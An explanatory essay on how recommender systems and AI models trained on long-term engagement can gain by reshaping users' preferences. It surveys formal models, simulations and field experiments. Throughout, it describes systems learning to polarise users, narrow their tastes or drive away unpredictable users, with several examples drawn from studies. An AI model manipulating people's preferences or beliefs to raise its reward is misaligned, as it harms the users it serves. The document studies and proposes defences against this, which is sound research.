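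Suppose a viewer with broad tastes clicks on 20 of every 100 items, because the feed often misjudges what he is in the mood for. If a few months of crime clips left him wanting little else, the feed might get 80 clicks per 100 items by showing him only crime clips. If crime clips in January lead to extra clicks in March, a system trained on clicks from both months can learn to favour crime clips in January. It can learn this without any concept of a preference, because for the purposes of training, the viewer's tastes are just another part of the world that its actions affect.

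In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell writes that this effect may be contributing to polarisation and extremism in many countries, though he gives no data to support this. He recommends building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine might still meet its objective by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, which Russell lists as an unsolved problem.

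His argument about clicks is weaker than it looks, because extra clicks may only mean that a feed has found something that suits a user's existing tastes, as with the music fan and her YouTube recommendations. Changing people's tastes is also slow and uncertain, so a feed might gain far more by serving their existing tastes better. To work out when a feed gains more by changing preferences than by serving them, we need a model in which preferences can change.

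### A model with changing preferences

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of possible situations, a set of actions, a rule for what happens next based only on the present situation and action, and one reward function that scores every step. A fixed reward function works well for chess, where checkmate is worth the same whenever it happens, but it can't represent a user whose tastes shift.

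Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose a version that can, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- **S**, the states, which describe the situation outside the person's head, such as which videos are available.
- **A**, the actions the system can take, including which video to show.
- **Θ**, the person's possible cognitive states. Each one, written θ, covers everything in the person's head that affects how they judge what happens.
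- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the transition rule. It gives the probability that the situation becomes s′ and the person's cognitive state becomes θ′, if the system takes action a when they are s and θ.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)**, a separate reward function for each cognitive state, which scores the step from s to s′.

The transition rule covers the person as well as the world, so one action can change both. The same event can also score differently depending on the person's cognitive state, because each state has its own reward function. A day with a puzzle book might be worth 0 to a woman who wants to travel, and 6 to the same woman after the provider has changed her preferences.

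A cognitive state includes more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about their judgements at that moment, which also reflects their beliefs, moods and biases. If the provider falsely told the traveller that her resort had flooded, her reward function would change even if her underlying tastes did not. The researchers doubt that every such change should count as a change in preference, but they think it is very hard to tell which ones should. Their results therefore apply to many kinds of influence, not just preference reshaping.

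A single reward function that treats the person's preferences as part of the situation works mathematically, but someone must first decide how to score a whole sequence of events. For example, if a woman dislikes puzzle books on Monday and loves them by Friday, someone has to choose whether to judge the week by her Monday or her Friday preferences.

### Scoring each moment by that moment's preferences

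Real-time reward is one way of choosing. It scores every step by the preferences the person has at that step:

total = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The small numbers count steps, and the sum continues up to the horizon. The rule is appealing because the person living through a moment seems well placed to judge it. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven other rules, each of which has its own problems.

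Companies that train recommender systems for long-term engagement come close to using real-time reward. A click on Tuesday reflects what the user felt like clicking that day, and training adds it to Wednesday's clicks. Nobody asks her on Tuesday what she thinks of the feed she will enjoy on Wednesday. The match is only approximate because it assumes, among other things, that her history reveals enough about her current state of mind for the system to respond to it, and that people in the same state of mind change in the same ways. Training a chatbot would be similar if its developers collected a thumbs up or down after every reply and used the total for the conversation as the reward.

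Clicks are also a doubtful measure of satisfaction. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that platforms infer what users want from their behavior, although many users seem to regret the time they spend there. If people click on things they don't really want, a feed could gain clicks by strengthening a habit that its user would rather not have, even if she became no more satisfied.

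### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll and colleagues' central example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If the system later does nothing, he returns to his original state. In that state, Bob scores a step at 10 if the system leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy content. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and conspiracy content at 100.

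Under real-time reward, the original Bob judges the system's first attempt to influence him, and the system loses 100 points. By the next step Bob has become a conspiracy theorist and gives the same action 100 points, which cancels the loss. From the third step on, the system has a net gain.

| Steps counted | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it shows conspiracies every time |
|---|---|---|
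| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H and influencing Bob earns 100H − 200, so influencing him earns more when H is three or more. A system with a horizon of one or two steps would leave the original Bob alone. But if Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system met him, even a system that counted only the present step would keep showing him conspiracies, because stopping would immediately lower its reward by 100 points.

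Someone who likes real-time reward could accept this result. If the numbers are right, Bob is miserable for one step and delighted for nine, which seems worthwhile. Heathwood uses similar reasoning to conclude that a person would be better off taking the complacency pill. But the total is meaningful only if a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the conspiracy theorist he becomes, and von Weizsäcker refused to compare satisfaction across different tastes.

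A critic might instead say that −100 is not low enough. If the original Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first step low enough to outweigh everything that follows. That score would have to be below −800 over ten steps and below −8,900 over a hundred. Carroll and colleagues reply that the other Bob could then raise his own scores until influence again produced the higher total. The two Bobs could keep adjusting their scores in this way indefinitely.

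Real-time reward can favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In another of their examples, a person in his original state gives 5 points when the system does nothing and 0 when it influences him. Once influenced, he gives 25 points when the system does nothing and 20 when it influences him again. He would rather be left alone in either state, yet over ten steps doing nothing earns 50, whereas influencing him nine times and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system gains only because he now gives everything a higher number. If the numbers were survey answers, he might not be more satisfied, since he may just be rating more generously.

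### What counts as influence

Bob's preferences would have stayed the same without the system, so the system clearly changed them. Most people's preferences change even without a system, so Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a baseline, the course a person's preferences would take if the system always did nothing. This course can involve chance, so they compare probabilities. A policy influences someone if it makes any sequence of cognitive states more or less likely than inaction would.

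By this definition, a system also influences people when it stops them from changing, like the music service that would have kept the student from coming to love the string quartet.

An influence incentive exists when every best-scoring policy influences the person's preferences. If at least one best-scoring policy leaves those preferences on their baseline course, there is no such incentive, even if others influence them.

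Earlier researchers had mostly reserved "incentive" for cases in which a system scores higher because it changes the person. The broader definition also includes side effects. Suppose a company rewarded its feed only for choosing videos at random. The feed would score no higher by changing anyone's tastes, but a year of random videos would probably change them anyway, so the feed would have an influence incentive under this definition. This makes the term a little misleading, but it is useful in practice because it covers harm that a system causes by accident.

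The definition depends heavily on what doing nothing means, which is far from obvious for a feed. Researchers who study social media have compared feeds with chronological posts, other recommender systems, random posts, and no platform at all. Suppose a viewer would spend 20% of his viewing time on crime clips with no feed, 40% with a chronological feed, and 60% with the actual feed. The actual feed has then raised his share of crime clips by 40 points compared with no feed, but by only 20 compared with a chronological one. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be with a human tutor, who would also change what pupils want.

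### When influence is bound to pay

Bob's scores are invented, so they show only that a system can gain by influencing someone. Carroll and colleagues also prove a theorem about when it must gain. The theorem covers cases with a finite number of situations and actions and two cognitive states, one original and one influenced. The outcome of each action is certain. The system can cause the influenced state by taking a particular action in a situation it can reach, and the person can't return to the original state afterward.

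For each policy, they work out the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Suppose some policy earns a higher average after the person has changed than any policy can earn without changing them:

average after influence − best average without influence > ε

where ε is some amount above zero. Then there is a horizon beyond which every best-scoring policy influences the person.

The proof relies on the system losing points only while it changes someone, then earning more at every step afterwards. Suppose a feed earns 10 points a step from a viewer as he is. Changing him takes four steps, over which the feed loses 50 points in total, and it then earns 12 points a step. Over H steps, the feed earns 10H if it leaves him alone and 12(H − 4) − 50 if it changes him. The totals are equal at 49 steps, and changing him earns more from step 50 on. If the change raised the feed's earnings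 to only 10.1 points a step, changing him would still earn more eventually, but not until step 905.

The full proof builds a policy that goes to the situation where influence is possible, influences the person, and from then on does whatever earns the higher average reward. Over an endless run, any reward lost on the way there doesn't affect the average. The policy's lead over any policy that leaves the person alone therefore keeps growing, eventually by more than ε per step. Since there are finitely many such policies, some horizon is long enough for it to beat them all.

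The theorem doesn't quite apply to Bob, because he recovers whenever the system leaves him alone. But the same reasoning works for him, since the system can get an average reward of almost 100 a step by keeping him influenced, compared with 10 for doing nothing.

A change can meet the condition without being bad for people. A tutoring program would meet it if pupils who had learned to love mathematics rated the program higher for the rest of their schooling. The condition fails if a system can already please people as much as anyone can be pleased, because changing them would not increase its reward. The condition holds most easily for people whose present wants are hard to meet, such as the would-be travellers.

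### Long and short horizons

The theorem seems to be a reason to use short horizons. If it takes 20 steps to get someone interested in chess, a system whose training covers only 10 can't complete the change, so it never learns whether the change would increase its reward. Even a system with time to change someone may not have time to make up for the reward it loses by doing so, which is why a system with a horizon of two steps doesn't change the original Bob's preferences.

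Clickbait is a case where a short horizon is worse. A misleading headline gets an immediate click, but users who feel cheated trust the feed less afterwards. Suppose an honest news story earns 5 points and a misleading headline earns 8, after which the disappointed user gives 1 point to anything she sees. A myopic feed, which counts only the present step, shows her the misleading headline. Training with a longer horizon also counts the later losses. Starting with the headline earns 9 points over two steps and 17 over ten, while showing only honest news earns 10 and 50. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons.

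A feed with a two-step horizon could score even higher in this example, with 13 points, by showing honest news and then the misleading headline. If its task ends after two steps, the user sees the headline at the second step. If the feed makes a new two-step plan every day, it shows honest news each day and puts the headline off until the next, so she never sees it.

A longer horizon that removes clickbait may reward other kinds of influence. For example, a feed might now have time to build a compulsive habit. There may also be no single cutoff between horizons that reward influence and horizons that don't. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing him loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time, as if he were slowly tiring of a new hobby. Influence is the better plan only at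 horizons from 6 to 15 steps, so a company that tested its system at 5 steps and at 20 would miss the problem.

It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. Suppose a feed always picks the video after which it predicts the longest viewing session, as Carroll and colleagues say YouTube was doing in 2016. The feed looks myopic because it makes one choice at a time, but the length of a session depends on what it shows later. When the company retrains the prediction model on recent sessions, the predictions come to reflect the effects of those later choices. The feed then chooses differently, which produces new sessions to train on. With accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same policy that a system trained on whole sessions would learn. In practice, predictions are imperfect, users' circumstances change, and companies filter what the feed selects, so nobody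 knows how closely real feeds approach that policy. Still, calling a recommender myopic is not much reassurance if its score is a forecast of the distant future.

### The same numbers in a different story

If real-time reward gives the wrong answer for Bob, an alternative is to let one of the two Bobs judge every step. The two disagree completely. The table shows how each would judge ten steps using only his own preferences.

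| Policy | Judged by the original Bob | Judged by the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracies | 100 | −1,000 |
| Always show conspiracies | −1,000 | 1,000 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Most readers will still think the original Bob should decide, since the other Bob exists only because a machine fed him conspiracy theories.

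The researchers then tell a different story with identical numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, and she stays tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people would now side with the energised Diana, whose preferences the AI produced. The same numbers would fit a piano teacher whose pupil hated being told to practise but was later glad of it.

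A rule based only on the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike. If the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such rule gets at least one of them wrong. This is a problem for developers because a general-purpose assistant may deal with people like both of them, and its training normally reduces what they want to scores.

An obvious objection is that the numbers leave out important differences between the two cases. Diana may have hired the trainer and asked for nudges, whereas Bob asked for nothing. Exercise is good for her, and Bob's new beliefs are presumably false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, and that their model cannot directly express preferences about being changed. It scores what happens to people in each state of mind, but not the change from one state to another. Ammann thinks the change itself matters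 most, and judges it by whether people directed it and could have stopped it.

So the result is less deep than it may first appear, but adding the missing facts would be hard because someone would have to decide which facts count. Even Diana's case isn't settled. If she is ill, or has good reasons for wanting an evening on the sofa, the trainer is just pestering her. In another example, from Carroll and colleagues, a woman called Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her some. The assistant can't obey both requests, and knowing more about Alice wouldn't by itself determine which one it should obey. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice could end up truly satisfied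 with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

### From an incentive to a real system

An influence incentive is a fact about which policies would score best, and real training may not find those policies. A system learns only from what it tries, and when a change takes months to pay off, its effect is hard to separate from everything else that affected a user's clicks in the meantime. The theorem guarantees that some horizon is long enough, but in a given case that horizon might be far longer than any company's training covers. Carroll and colleagues say it is still an open question whether current recommenders have learned harmful long-term influence.

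Their model also assumes knowledge that developers would have to learn from data, including how each person's preferences respond to each action. They see this as a strength, because if it is unclear what a system should do even when it has complete knowledge of people's preferences, better data alone won't settle the matter. That seems right about whose preferences should count. But it doesn't help us estimate how often real systems change people, since a system with poor data may fail to find a way to do so.

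Removing the incentive wouldn't guarantee that a system left people's preferences alone. If a policy that changes preferences ties for the top score with one that doesn't, there is no incentive by the definition above, but training could still produce the one that changes them. To find out what ordinary training produces, researchers need to measure users' preferences at every step, which is easiest in a simulation.

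## Simulated recommenders that make users predictable or easy to satisfy

Three studies from 2020 to 2022 tested how training shapes a recommender that could gain by changing its users. The users were simulated, and their tastes changed by rules the researchers wrote. The studies are early work on a very small scale. In one, each system took less than half an hour to train on a laptop.

### Changing whom or what a system predicts

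*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by steering its users as well as by learning what they like. The paper uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's incoming data caused by the system's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts.

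A recommender can change what its users want or who they are. Suppose a news site predicts clicks correctly 80% of the time for 50 readers and 40% of the time for another 50, for an overall accuracy of 60%. If 40 of the less predictable readers get annoyed and leave, accuracy rises to 73%, although nobody's tastes have changed. Only a change in what users want could count as preference reshaping, but a company that looked only at accuracy couldn't tell it from a change in the audience.

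Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the system would learn that behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it wouldn't. The system pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For example, a news site has an incentive to drive away unpredictable readers whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. A myopic recommender may never learn to do this, because its training doesn't count who comes back tomorrow. A different training method might reveal the incentive, but the recommender still might not pursue it if it couldn't identify which articles drive people away.

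### Two tests of short-sighted learners

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out which training methods reveal such incentives. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive it can detect.

In the first, a learner guesses two numbers at every step. Both vary randomly around zero, so 0 is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly 0 at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing 0 every time gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the error of 1 on the second, so the total falls to about 1.25. A learner that minimises only its present error should never learn to do this.

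The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect, because the benefit of cooperating always comes later.

With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The scoring rule stayed the same and each learner still trained only on its present score, yet large populations often failed. A large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to give up points now for more later, which the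 outer loop then copies.

One reason is that the outer loop checks scores after several steps, by which time the gains from cooperating have outweighed the initial sacrifice. But some populations failed even when it checked after every step. The researchers suggest that selection then favored cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too and is being rewarded for that earlier choice. They found a similar effect without an outer loop in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In 10 of 30 runs, learners that counted only the present reward ended up mostly cooperating. These learners always defected unless the researchers gave them a particular starting history.

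These results make it harder to rely on short horizons as a safeguard. A company might train its feed to count only the next click, but if it keeps whichever version did best last month, it is also running a slow outer loop that selects for results over a month.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner gives up points to improve its environment and then moves on, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. The sacrifice no longer helps a learner outscore its rivals, so selection stops favouring that behaviour. In both tests, rotation reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen in ordinary training, although populations of ten learners with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

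The researchers then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted what each reader would click and chose an article for the top of the page. Seeing a topic there always made that type of reader more interested in it, and readers became more loyal the more the top article interested them. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left.

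The drift also happened without the outer loop, because the researchers had built it into the site. The outer loop increased the drift only for recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate recommenders caused less drift with the outer loop than without it.

Swapping didn't reduce the drift on the news site. Its main effect there was to slow down learning in recommenders that had no outer loop. In the two tests, a learner that moves to another copy faces the same problem, but the 20 copies of the news site each developed a different audience, even though they began with identical readers. A recommender that had learned to serve crime fans might therefore be moved to an audience of travel fans. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable when the best behaviour differs between copies. Real audiences differ from the start, so a company that tried swapping would probably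 have the same trouble.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied recommenders designed to plan ahead. They define user tampering as such a system changing people's opinions as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

They begin with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because he noticed his friends in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The recommender's reward therefore depends partly on opinions it never observes, and its recommendations can change those opinions.

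In the simulation, a feed shows a user 30 posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on any other post. The rule for how users change was inspired by research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan. Each right-wing post shown to a left-wing user multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a maximum of 75%. Left-wing posts affect right-wing users in the same way.

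The feed learned a policy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it tested a left-wing user with centrist and left-wing material. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts for the rest of the session. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and followed the same pattern with types of user that were absent from its training. It did not try to polarise the centrist user, who could not be changed under the built-in rule.

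At the average multiplier, eight right-wing posts would raise the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to about 61%. If the feed didn't have to infer the user's politics, showing eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones would get about 14 clicks, compared with 12 for showing left-wing posts throughout. In practice, it had to use some posts to infer them. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the feed with a crude alternative that showed random posts for the first third of the session and then only posts from whichever source had done best. The crude feed got similar rewards, though it also polarised users a little by chance.

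So the feed changed its users a great deal for very little gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarising policy, even though a much less harmful one scored nearly as well. But it may also be encouraging, since a small penalty might make the less harmful policy score higher.

The left-wing users already preferred left-wing posts, and the feed strengthened that preference without changing how they ranked the three sources. This follows from the rule the researchers wrote. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to reach the best policy with enough training, which large commercial systems can't use. The study is therefore better evidence that tampering can increase a recommender's reward than that a commercial feed would learn to do it. Sparr (2022) went further in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in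 Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, by rewarding simulated recommenders for changing users' opinions. The thesis is about what an operator could do deliberately, whereas the feed in the original study was rewarded only for clicks.

### Users whose tastes lie on a circle

In their 2022 study of preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues represented each user's taste and each item as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

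Simulated users tend to choose items they like, but with some randomness that depends on their position on the circle. Their choices are less random near 80° and much less random near 270°. Suppose a feed offers equal amounts of two kinds of item, one that matches a user's taste perfectly and one at a right angle to it. Under the study's rule, a user at 270° picks the matching kind 98% of the time, compared with 73% for a user at 80°, which makes the user at 270° both more predictable and easier to satisfy.

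The simulated users started at around 130°. They changed their tastes according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences, giving a weight of 0.9 to their present tastes and 0.1 to the tastes they might adopt. They were also quick to assume that the feed would continue as it began. If two-thirds of today's items were crime and one-third travel, they expected tomorrow's to be 89% crime. A feed could therefore change their tastes by making one taste look convenient.

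A recommender trained with a long horizon drove simulated users' tastes, represented as angles, towards 270°. Judged by users' tastes at the time, it earned 7.49 points of engagement, compared with 5.71 for a myopic recommender. Judged by their original tastes, the long-horizon system's choices scored −0.08 and the myopic system's scored 1.99. If a user's tastes move from 130° to 270°, they have shifted by 140°, so an item that suits the user perfectly now would have scored −0.77 by their original tastes.

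The researchers placed the two attractive regions on the circle themselves, and they say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Their users also had to pick something from every list and could never close the app. The experiment shows what training does when such regions exist and people drift towards convenient tastes, but not whether real tastes behave like this.

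### Safe shifts and the penalty

Carroll and colleagues propose that designers list a few "safe shifts", ways a person's tastes could change that the designers trust, and treat anything far from them as a warning sign, instead of trying to define a bad change in preferences. One candidate is no change at all. Another is how tastes would change if the user saw random recommendations. Ideally, the comparison would be with how tastes would develop if people could see everything available and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on people in that situation. Random recommendations are a substitute that at least don't favor any particular content.

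To train a system that stays close to these courses, they score each item a user picks in three ways and give the results equal weight:

score = value by present tastes + value by initial tastes + value by the tastes a random feed would have produced

The table gives the totals for recommenders trained with and without the two added terms, which penalize moving users away from the safe courses.

| Recommender | By present tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
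|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked best with a long horizon, since a system that plans ahead can also plan to avoid changing people. But it reduced engagement by about 30%, to below that of the plain myopic system, so a company paid for engagement would have a reason not to use it.

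The penalised long-horizon system also served its users' initial tastes better than their present ones, by 6.21 to 5.28. That looks protective if a feed changed their tastes, but a user who had come to love string quartets on her own might be annoyed to keep getting recommendations for what she used to like. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't try to keep people as they are, which is partly why they combine several standards. Krueger and colleagues had similarly argued that giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them, and often better.

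A real company would have to infer its users' tastes from clicks. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to do this using 10,000 simulated histories, some of which they held back for testing. They had to assume a known rule connecting tastes to choices, because otherwise the same clicks could come from many different tastes. A penalised system trained inside this model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves, with a combined score of 15.52 against 16.05.

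The model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the harmful one. Judged by users' initial tastes, the unpenalised long-horizon system scored −0.08, but the model estimated 1.28. The conditions were also favourable, because the histories came from feeds that recommended largely at random. A company's records would mostly come from feeds trained to attract clicks, which would make it harder to estimate what a random feed would have done.

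### Narrowing without any planning

The myopic recommender in the circle experiment moved users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less strongly, so the shift didn't require planning. A feed that shows people a little more of what they seem to like can make them like it more, which leads the feed to show them even more of it.

Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, worked out mathematically where such loops end. Their recommender is a bandit, an algorithm that learns from a rating after each recommendation and has to balance trying different items against repeating what has worked. It assumes that the user's tastes are fixed. In fact, the user moves a little towards every item shown:

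new taste = old taste + β × (item shown − old taste)

If β is 0.1, a viewer whose taste for crime is 0.3 moves to 0.37 after watching a clip that scores 1 for crime. β shrinks over time, because people's first experiences of something tend to affect them most.

In the version with one user, the recommender's estimate of the user's taste eventually becomes accurate, even though its assumption is false. Part of the match comes from the user moving towards what the feed was showing, though to the company it would all look like successful learning. The company couldn't tell from the final accuracy how large that part is.

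The tastes users end up with depend heavily on how much the recommender experiments. If it experiments a lot, everyone ends up with the same taste, whatever they liked at the beginning. If it mostly repeats its best guess, users settle on different tastes depending on what they liked at the beginning, and each comes to want mainly what the feed keeps showing. In an example with three items and three users, the users ended up with the same taste when the setting that favours best guesses was 7, and with different tastes when it was 8. An engineer might raise this setting to improve performance without thinking of it as a decision about what people will want.

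The change would probably improve the ratings as well. With the same three items, a user shown items completely at random would eventually give an average rating of about 0.65, while a user always shown the same item would eventually rate it 1. Earlier models that Lankireddy and colleagues review had similar results. In a 2021 model by Rossi and colleagues, making news recommendations less random made them more effective and polarised users' opinions more.

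These results depend on people being drawn towards what they see. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed nearly the opposite about politics, since their left-wing users came to like left-wing posts more after seeing right-wing ones. If those users had instead moved towards what they saw, the feed's second phase would have made them more moderate and reduced the clicks it got later. A recommender that had learned from one kind of user could therefore have the opposite effect on the other kind, and we cannot tell from these simulations which kind is more common.

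These simulations raise a problem for using a random feed as a baseline. In the bandit model, a random feed draws everyone towards the average of the catalogue. Carroll and colleagues also found that random recommendations shifted their simulated users' preferences, mostly towards the attractive region at 80°. If a company filled its catalogue with crime clips, a growing taste for them could count as a safe shift under this baseline.

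## Evidence from real feeds

In the simulations, researchers wrote the rules by which users' tastes changed. Nobody knows the rules for real people, so researchers have to give randomly chosen users different feeds and compare them afterwards. Such experiments could support three separate claims:

- Feeds change what people want or think.
- The change makes people easier to satisfy or to predict.
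- The system makes the change because its training rewards it.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A difference in what people watch doesn't show that a feed has changed their tastes, because people with fixed tastes will watch different films if the feed offers different ones. To test whether a change made people easier to satisfy, researchers would have to offer the same items to changed and unchanged users and see who liked more of them. Even then, the benefit to the system could be an accident, just as a cook who likes salty food may sell more drinks without intending to. To find out whether training produced the change because it benefited the system later, researchers would have to compare systems trained with and without credit for that later benefit.

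### The experiment on X

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a feed changes people. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic one, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm off as well as on.

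The table gives both effects in standard deviations, compared with people who kept their existing feed. Affective polarisation means liking one's own party much more than the other.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy and news attitudes (higher is more conservative) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
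| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the 0.14 and 0.12 estimates are statistically distinguishable from zero. The shift in attitudes is small, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who didn't. Those who switched also ranked issues such as immigration and crime higher among their policy priorities. This ranking is the closest the study comes to measuring preferences, as most of the other questions were about beliefs and opinions. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than party loyalties.

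Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift, and the accounts people followed help to explain why. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if those people returned to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the study, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

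The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been different to begin with. They were slightly older and more educated. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but the survey may have missed others, such as a desire for control. Most participants reported their own compliance. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly moved.

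The experiment doesn't show that the new opinions made anyone easier to satisfy. Engagement rose, but posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average, so people might have used X more even if their opinions had stayed the same. We also don't know why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. It may have learned that they attract clicks, or the company may have wanted to promote them. Either could be true even if training never rewarded changing anyone's opinions.

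### The null results from Meta

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election had found no such shift. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. According to a summary by IDDP (2023), a research institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Yet the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

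*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes another experiment, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. This had no measurable effect on eight attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* notes that reducing reshared posts didn't change attitudes either.

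Gauthier and colleagues think the chronological-feed experiment missed the algorithm's influence because its participants had already been using the algorithm. The participants had found accounts they liked and kept following them after the switch. This explanation fits the X results, where switching the algorithm off also had no effect. It fits the experiment on like-minded sources less well, because the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources that people still followed. The one-third cut may have been too small to change opinions, or opinions may last without constant reinforcement.

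If this explanation is right, researchers can't learn much about a feed's past influence by switching it off. The viewer who came to love crime clips because of his feed would presumably still love them a month after it stopped choosing what he watches. So if researchers found no change in his tastes, the feed might never have influenced them, or its influence might have lasted.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, users rated how they felt after individual tweets, a more direct measure of their reactions. Compared with tweets from a chronological feed, tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking made them feel better about their own political side and worse about the other. The researchers say it is unclear whether such effects last. They also point out that the Meta experiment couldn't detect an indirect effect, in which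 ranking changes what people write and therefore what everyone reads.

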